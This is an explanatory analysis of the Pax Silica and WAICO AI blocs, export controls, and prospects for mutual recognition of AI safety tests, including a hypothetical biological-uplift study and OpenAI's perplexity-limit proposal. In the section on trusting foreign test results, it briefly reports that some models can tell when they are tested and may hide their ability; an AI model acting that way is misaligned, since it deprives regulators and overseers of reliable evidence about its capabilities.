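Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration when the initiative launched in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The list comes from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

The declaration is a political commitment. Most of the promises in the full text, published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, begin with verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Signatories intend to cooperate on screening investments and to respond together to dumping and state-backed overcapacity. They consider it important to coordinate how they enforce their own rules for keeping sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern", though the text never names China. They also seek to build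 and use only "trusted" networks and data centres, free from control by countries of concern.

The Pax Silica declaration sets no formal membership criteria and creates no secretariat, council or voting procedure. Members are supposed to be trusted partners, and in practice the United States decides who qualifies. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States combines the common declaration with separate bilateral agreements. NASA works with its Artemis partners in much the same way.

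Pax Silica's membership grew quickly in 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, counted 24 members in June, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that ten of them had signed that week. ITIF put the total at 25 in August, as did RUSI in October. Counts vary partly because some signatories are not countries. Bean lists the European Union and Taiwan in addition to 24 countries. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

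Pax Silica has produced few results so far. The examples Helberg gave in June were $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an economic zone in the Philippines. Bean supports the initiative but reports complaints that it is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. He also notes that these projects depend on partnerships with private companies, which had not yet been announced.

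Thirty-five governments signed a second text at the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. They say they want a "pro-growth regulatory environment", more computing power and more cross-border investment, and they will explore jointly exporting AI systems to other countries. The statement does not commit them to staying out of other AI organisations.

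### What WAICO's members have signed

WAICO has a stronger legal form than Pax Silica. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and governance and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system.

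The ministry's summary of the agreement does not mention a council, a budget or a voting rule. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a group of mostly post-Soviet telecommunications authorities, lists three main functions for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI products interoperable and supporting open-source software. A Chinese research institute expects WAICO also to coordinate rules for classifying the risks of large models, run a fund for training and computing in developing countries, and organise joint responses to AI-enabled attacks across borders, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The institute's view shows what some people in China want WAICO to become, but it is weak evidence of what the members have agreed.

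The founders include Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight signatures brought the total to 37, and later reports put it at 38.

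Signing the agreement does not bring it into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify it and that preparations for full operation were continuing. Treaties that create international organisations normally need several ratifications, so this one was almost certainly not yet in force. That would have left WAICO without legal power to act, although it already had a host city and a list of members.

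### The American exclusivity condition

Washington has asked countries to choose between the two groups, but it has not made the choice a written term of membership. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) first made the demand public on 14 August, describing a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft also calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It was undated and did not name China, and the department would not comment.

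Kazakhstan had prompted the letter by joining both groups within a few weeks. A US official argued that a country could not remain a credible partner in one AI bloc while taking part in a rival one, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

In October the State Department took a similar position publicly, telling the Associated Press that a member cannot count as a trusted partner if it is "substantively engaging" in projects that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Chan and Tang, 2026, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*). By November the department had still not sent the letter, according to Alekeyev's article on Kazakhstan's dual partnerships.

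The word "substantively" is ambiguous, which gives Washington some discretion. A government that signs the WAICO agreement but rarely attends meetings might pass the test, while one that hosts a WAICO computing centre might fail it. The United States could therefore tolerate Kazakhstan and still warn others not to follow. It could also punish a member without expelling it, by leaving it out of joint projects or delaying its chip licences.

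This is the reverse of American policy on the Moon, where officials welcomed every member of the Chinese-Russian project that signed the Artemis Accords. One likely reason is that signing the Accords gives a country no sensitive hardware, whereas Pax Silica's members expect access to advanced American technology. Another reason, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press, is that Washington already has a strong network of allies, while Beijing has to win over other countries to build a coalition.

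China has responded by presenting itself as the side that does not make countries choose. In August it argued that forcing countries to take sides would hold back progress and serve nobody's interests, ChinaTechNews reported. In October its embassy in Washington said that China and the United States should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that "AI should not be owned by major countries". China has good reason to want countries to belong to both blocs, because each American partner that joins WAICO makes the organisation look less like a Chinese bloc.

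### How four swing states have responded

Kazakhstan has the most to lose from a forced choice between the blocs. Its government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip designer Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. Kazakhstan also has cheap electricity and minerals needed for AI hardware, which give both powers a reason to keep it as a partner. "We don't want this binary choice," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told Chan and Tang. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai for WAICO's launch and said it could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

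Indonesia has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said that the country "should be able to be part of both" and choose the best system. Bean notes that Washington still includes Indonesia among the countries of interest for the second phase of the Panama logistics project, although Indonesia has not signed the declaration.

Singapore could be a harder test of the exclusivity condition than Kazakhstan has been. Singapore says it is considering joining WAICO, but it was among the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, and its state investor Temasek is one of three proposed backers of a Pax Silica fund. The State Department can treat Kazakhstan as an exception, but would find it harder to do the same for a founding member. If Singapore joined WAICO without consequences, other members would have little reason to take the warning seriously.

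Saudi Arabia works with both sides through its companies. The Saudi AI company Humain unveiled a platform in September based on a Chinese company's open model, and the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Saudi Arabia did not sign the June statement, although three of its neighbours did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). A government can therefore stay out of both blocs and still get technology from both powers, as long as the suppliers' governments allow it.

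### Export controls on both sides

Those permissions can matter more than membership. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though it has changed the limits several times. It also controls which other countries may buy the chips, so it can reward its partners. Washington relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE after the country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a report listed in mid-July 2026 beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

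On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

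American and Chinese export controls could conflict in a country such as Kazakhstan. Suppose a data centre there buys American chips under a licence that forbids Chinese companies to operate or inspect the equipment. Its owner can still download and run an open Chinese model without breaking either country's rules. But China might license the export of a restricted model only if the developer's own engineers install it and check how people use it. The owner could not then comply with both licences. Kazakhstan's membership of both blocs would not help, because the conflict would arise from the suppliers' export rules.

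### Where WAICO sits among other institutions

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare the organization's proposed design with existing institutions, whereas most commentary on WAICO predicts what it will do. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. They finished their draft in June, a month before the signing.

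They selected 15 international AI governance instruments and bodies and rated how strongly each emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Five of the ratings go into an orientation index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. The study also rates breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal), emphasis on closing the global AI divide from 0 to 2, and formalisation from 0 to 5, with one point each for a secretariat, a published charter, voting rules, a budget and a clear membership.

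| Instrument or body | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
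| Bletchley summit declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a clear orientation towards sovereignty and development, and Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap. They argue that the International Telecommunication Union, which also has nearly universal membership and works on the digital divide, is a technical agency inside the UN system and not a general AI governance body. They think WAICO will most likely help developing countries agree on common positions to take to larger forums, and is less likely to become a rival rule-maker.

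The index is a weak measure of an institution's emphasis on safety. A body that fully emphasised sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and ignored rights, would score 3 − 1 = +2, the same as WAICO. China's 2025 action plan, one of the texts behind WAICO, lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. A score of 0 is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that a text stresses both sides equally or mentions neither.

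The study does not include Pax Silica among its 15 cases, so it contrasts WAICO with Western-led bodies concerned with rights and safety, which the United States has partly moved away from, rather than with the coalition Washington now promotes. Pax Silica's declaration contains nothing on human rights and little on safety, but it does not emphasise sovereignty or the needs of poorer countries either. It would probably score near 0, close to the UN Dialogue, although the two have little in common.

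The study ends with expectations that later events can test:

| Expectation | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members will mostly be developing countries that are absent from Western-led bodies | Largely confirmed, since the publicly named signatories include no G7 or EU country |
| The founding arrangements will set no values-based or political condition | Consistent with China's descriptions of the agreement and its open invitation to other countries |
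| Few members will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a values-based group launched in 2020 | Holds so far for most named members, but Brazil belongs to both, and Singapore would too if it joined |

These results support the study's account of who would join, but they are weaker evidence of how WAICO will behave. Guey and colleagues had to rate WAICO from China's statements of intent, but rated several of the others from negotiated legal texts. Founding announcements tend to promise something to everyone, and negotiation later removes some of those promises. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this problem and score formalisation separately to limit its effect. They also acknowledge that they chose the two main dimensions themselves and did not formally test whether different coders would reach the same scores.

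### Institutions outside both blocs

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it that day, as did Georgia, which has since joined WAICO. The Council of Europe (2024) drafted the convention with several non-member governments. Its parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It therefore applies more readily to a police force's facial recognition system than to a military programme for attacking foreign computer networks.

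The UN has two newer bodies with much wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss policy. The panel reports each year to the Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules. Pan (2025), in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, reported that both the EU and the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, spoke in favour of the new bodies. The developing countries stressed sovereignty and fair access to AI, while the EU stressed shared knowledge.

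The United States objects to giving the UN this role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's 40 experts, while 117 voted in favour.

China says it supports the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, according to China Daily. It gives up little by taking this position, because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and any decision there would be non-binding. China also has an alternative in WAICO, which it founded outside the UN. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and did not treat it as a challenge.

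### Is either bloc an AI safety regime?

An AI safety regime needs rules or bodies meant to prevent serious harm. Suppose a company in a member state of either bloc develops a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The Pax Silica declaration does not require the state to test the model, delay its release or warn other members. WAICO's members could raise the matter under their goal of "safe" AI, but nothing China has published about the agreement obliges them to act. In both blocs, the response would depend on domestic law and the company.

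Pax Silica's leaders do not present it as a safety body. Helberg told IANS that there is "no ceiling to technology" and described AI more as an economic opportunity than as something to constrain. Control over chips can still work as a safety measure toward countries outside the coalition, because training the most powerful models requires large numbers of chips and export controls may slow those countries down. It does not restrain the members, who are trying to get more computing power and build more capable systems. Pax Silica could be used to enforce a safety rule, but its members have not agreed on one.

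WAICO has a better claim on paper, because safety is among its purposes. Its work on standards could eventually include tests for dangerous capabilities. The Chinese institute whose analysis China Policy summarised also considers cooperation with the United States feasible on extreme risks, including models that could help people make biological weapons. But WAICO's priorities are access and development, and it is not yet fully operating. China is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier, so any WAICO safety rule would depend mainly on whether China accepted limits on itself.

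Neither coalition is an AI safety regime today, but their rivalry can affect safety by influencing which governments trust one another and share technical information.

### The five tests

The answers differ for membership, technology and safety rules:

| Test | Membership | Chips and models | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a state or firm be on both sides? | Yes, but Washington says members should not | Often, if both suppliers' governments allow it | Yes, since neither bloc has any |
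| Do obligations contradict? | Not in the known texts | They could, through licence conditions | No |
| Shared floor | The UN, which both leaders belong to | Common technical standards | Little beyond voluntary standards and declarations |
| Gateways | Kazakhstan, informally | Open models and online access | None between the blocs |
| Direction | Towards exclusion in words, though not yet in practice | More controls on both sides | Unclear |

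The founding texts come closest to contradicting each other where Pax Silica members aim to use only networks and data centres free from control by countries of concern. WAICO does not appear to require its members to use Chinese equipment, so a state can attend its meetings and still pursue that aim. Accepting a Chinese-run data centre as part of WAICO's development work, however, would conflict with it.

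Open models are the most useful link between the two technology markets. On Humain's platform, a customer can combine a Chinese model with a country's American chip supply, and neither government had to negotiate an agreement for this. The link is less secure than a phone's ability to read rival navigation signals, because Chinese companies may stop releasing their best models or Beijing may restrict new ones. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall behind newer models.

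Membership in the two AI blocs is closer to becoming mutually exclusive than membership in the rival lunar blocs was. The United States has publicly called the two AI memberships incompatible, although it has neither sent the letter nor visibly penalised the only country that holds both. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September also gives American officials a reason not to insist on exclusivity, since they would be telling smaller countries to avoid a partner that the United States is itself talking to. Singapore's decision on WAICO, and Washington's response to it, will be better evidence of whether countries can belong to both blocs than either government's statements.

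## Whether AI safety rules in different blocs could recognise each other

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has safety rules, so any mutual recognition would have to apply to their members' domestic rules. The most important are those of the European Union, the United States and China, and these differ even within a bloc. The EU and the United States both signed the Pax Silica declaration, but the EU regulates the most capable models by law, while the US federal government relies on voluntary testing and some states have passed their own laws.

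### The rules in late 2026

European and American rules apply to a model mainly according to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, while China's binding rules apply according to who can use the service.

| | European Union | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with the heaviest duties from 10²⁵ operations or if the regulator designates the model | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
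| Named risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes with little human control, loss of control | Binding rules: illegal content, discrimination, privacy. Voluntary framework: also CBRN weapons and loss of control |
| Testing | Model evaluation, with outside evaluators under the code of practice unless an exception applies | The developer's own risk assessment, and disclosure of any outside evaluation | Security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion |
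| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | Serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, under a general rule |
| Enforcer | The European Commission's AI Office | State attorneys general | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese and American ones. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act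 rules and new transparency requirements* explains, but this does not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

The Act describes those duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying, and it could submit foreign test results as part of its evidence.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the consultancy KPMG. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Their compute threshold is ten times Europe's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for only three models above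 the states' threshold and about fifteen between that and Europe's. The true numbers may be higher, since companies often keep their training compute secret.

The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The pre-release testing framework that the White House issued in June is also voluntary. In September six American companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from the same month would override state AI laws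 and let Washington block unsafe models.

Foreign governments lack an obvious American partner for a recognition agreement, because California has a binding law but cannot make treaties, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but does not license them.

China's main binding rules are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Under technical requirements from 2024, which later became a national standard, providers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A failure rate of one in ten may be reasonable for offensive content, but a model that gave usable weapons advice that often would be very dangerous. The 2023 measures also exempt services that are not open to the public in mainland China, so a model meant only for export may never go through these tests.

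The more extreme dangers appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Version 1.0 (2024) was partly an attempt to build consensus with foreign governments and companies. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse and a scheme for grading risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and a principle on preventing loss of control, according to China Daily. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes annual updates to the framework as the regulator's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

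On paper, all three governments worry about biological weapons and loss of control, but they differ on whether to require companies to act on these risks.

CSIS found that nine Western and international frameworks largely agree on method. All of them call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. According to CSIS, this is because the same companies and experts took part in most of the drafting. For example, the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio supported an early California bill and then helped lead work on the EU code. None of the nine is a Chinese government framework, so their similarity is weak evidence that the two blocs would agree. There is a small link between the blocs, since the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed one of the nine, the commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

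### Four ways to connect different rules

Harmonisation means that both sides adopt the same rule. New York came close in March 2026, when it amended its law to align with California's, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

Under equivalence, each side keeps its own rule but accepts compliance with the other's as good enough. California's law, for example, lets state officials allow a developer to follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The EU's adequacy decisions on personal data also work this way.

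Mutual recognition of tests commits the two sides to less than mutual recognition of rules. Each side keeps its own rules and makes its own decisions but accepts test results from the other's laboratories, so a regulator can fully trust a foreign result and still reject the product.

A crosswalk is a table that matches the terms and requirements in one set of rules with those in another. In 2023 the US standards institute NIST and Singapore's government published one that links NIST's risk management framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. Crosswalks and the shared management standard ISO/IEC 42001 can both save a company from writing the same document twice, but neither obliges a government to accept anything.

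### How drug regulators learned to trust each other's inspections

Medicines are a working example of mutual recognition. A drug regulator must know that a factory follows good manufacturing practice, so American inspectors used to visit European plants that European inspectors had already checked. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed in principle to rely on each other's inspections. The medicines part of the agreement never became fully operational, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to be satisfied with every national inspectorate in Europe.

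From 2014 the FDA sent staff to observe audits of those inspectorates. The two sides amended the agreement in 2017, and that November the FDA accepted the inspectorates of eight EU countries. It accepted the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement.

Three features made the arrangement acceptable. The regulators assessed each other's inspectorates as a whole, so they did not have to check every factory report. They also signed a confidentiality commitment that let the FDA share full inspection reports, including trade secrets, with the EU. Either side may still inspect a plant itself if it has doubts, and each decides separately which drugs to approve.

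Cooperation with China has gone less far. China's drug regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation in 2017 and now helps write shared guidelines on testing medicines with its American and European counterparts. But the US and China have not agreed to rely on each other's inspectors, and the FDA still sends its own to Chinese factories.

AI regulators have much less experience to rely on than drug regulators. The EU's AI Office has existed only since 2024, and nobody has a long record of which AI tests predict real harm, whereas the FDA had decades of experience with faulty factories. AI developers may also change a model several times a year, while drug manufacturers need permission to change their processes.

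### A Chinese model on the European market

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai tests a Chinese company's model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the company then offers the model in Germany. The EU's AI Office would have to decide whether to rely on the Shanghai result.

The laboratory recruits 60 volunteers with no biological training and asks them to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen on paper. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may use both the internet and the model, with its refusals switched off so that the test measures its underlying ability. Experts mark the plans out of 100. The internet group averages 20 points and the model group 28, so access to the model adds 8 points.

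In this example, the model passes the Chinese rule, which fails a model only if the people using it average more than 50 points. The same result triggers extra safeguards under the European rule, which requires them if a model adds more than 5 points to its users' average. Both thresholds are invented. The real EU code lets developers define their own risk levels, which makes comparison even harder.

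With harmonised rules, the same limit would apply in China and the EU. Under equivalence, the AI Office would accept the Chinese pass and the model would go on sale without further safeguards. Under mutual recognition of tests, the office would accept the figures of 20 and 28 from Shanghai without having to repeat the experiment, but would apply its own limit and demand the safeguards. A crosswalk would show officials which Chinese risk grade corresponds to which European one, but would not determine their decision.

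Even an honestly reported result may be too uncertain to use. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 30 is √(15²/30 + 15²/30), or about 3.9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's effect then runs from about 0 to 16 points, which is too wide to show whether the effect is above or below the European limit of 5. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 190 people in each group. A laboratory working to the Chinese limit of 50 would have no reason to pay for the larger study, because 28 is already far below that limit. Different thresholds can therefore make one side's evidence inadequate for the other, even if both trust the people who collected it.

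The AI Office would have to be confident of several other things:

| What the office must be able to trust | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The company is selling the same model that the laboratory tested | Developers update models often and may keep the weights (the model's learned numerical values) secret |
| The test measured dangerous ability | The laboratory may withhold its questions, which could help an attacker or leak into training data |
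| The testers got the model to perform as well as it can | Their methods may be trade secrets |
| The model did not hide its ability | Some models can tell when they are in a test |
| The laboratory reported unwelcome results | It may depend on the company or the government |
| Somebody will report later problems | Chinese law may restrict sending the data abroad, and the deadlines differ |

Secrecy limits what evaluators can share even within one country. When the American non-profit METR prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it had extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. The study concerned AI's contribution to research, but records of a biological test would be at least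 as sensitive. A regulator from a rival bloc would probably see less than METR's readers did.

Governments can also block access to the model itself. CSIS reports that in June 2026 a US export control directive cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. While such an order applies, European officials cannot rerun an American test on the models it covers, even though the EU is a member of Pax Silica.

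If the Chinese company publishes the model's weights, the AI Office can avoid most of these problems by running its own tests. CAISI did this in 2025, when it evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But anyone else can also download the weights and remove the safeguards. For closed models, inspectors from both sides could watch a test together, as the FDA did with European audits, but the Chinese government would have to let European officials into a laboratory that handles weapons-related questions.

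### Common tests, with China mostly outside

The best evidence that countries can measure AI risks together is a network of government testing institutes, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

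By July 2025 members had completed three joint tests. In the November 2024 exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same open model and found that small differences in set-up could change its scores. The next exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Participants tested ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and compared automatic grading with human judgement.

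The July 2025 exercise dealt with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants.

In San Diego the network's members reached a preliminary consensus on how to run automated evaluations. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what they agreed and what they had not settled. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. The joint tests show that institutes in friendly countries can improve one another's methods. They are weaker evidence that mutual recognition would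 work, because no member has had to accept another's result in a decision about releasing a model.

China does not belong to the network. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which several leading Chinese research institutions set up in early 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it mainly as a body that represents China in international discussions, with little role in domestic testing. That makes it a useful contact but a poor candidate for a recognition agreement, which needs a partner able to vouch for test results.

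Chinese researchers study the same dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with warning levels and firmer red lines in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The laboratory also tested a range of models against it. Foreign institutes could try to reproduce those results on open models without needing an agreement between governments.

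Individual scientists have cooperated across the divide more easily than governments. More than 100 researchers, including people from American AI companies and from Tsinghua University, contributed to the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, published in May 2025. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that competitors could share because it gives none of them much of an advantage, such as better methods for measuring danger. The document contains no thresholds or duties.

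The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on what AI can do and how to limit the risks. It is separate from the UN's scientific panel. Experts nominated by both China and the United States advised on the first edition, published in January 2025. The US government declined to back the second edition in February 2026, while China supported it. Shared evidence can therefore lose a major power's support for reasons that have little to do with the science.

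The 2026 edition also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, partly because some models can distinguish a test from real work. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. If a developer cannot interpret its own results with confidence, a foreign regulator has even less reason to treat them as proof of safety.

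### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that does not depend on any particular danger. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

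A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of *N* tokens, the average loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

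Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, repeated the call for agreed limits on 30 November, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

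One clear advantage of perplexity over the compute thresholds in European and American law is that it accounts for improvements in training methods. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, so a fixed number of operations corresponds to a more capable model each year.

Comparing companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, for a loss of 0.69 per token, and the other into 1,600, for a loss of 0.56. Only the second would fall below a limit of 0.60. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any such limit.

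Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage would remove this distortion, but the companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished code, which it would be unlikely to share with a competitor. A neutral body would have to keep a test text secret from every developer and choose a fair mix of languages, since a Chinese company may have trained on more Chinese text and less English.

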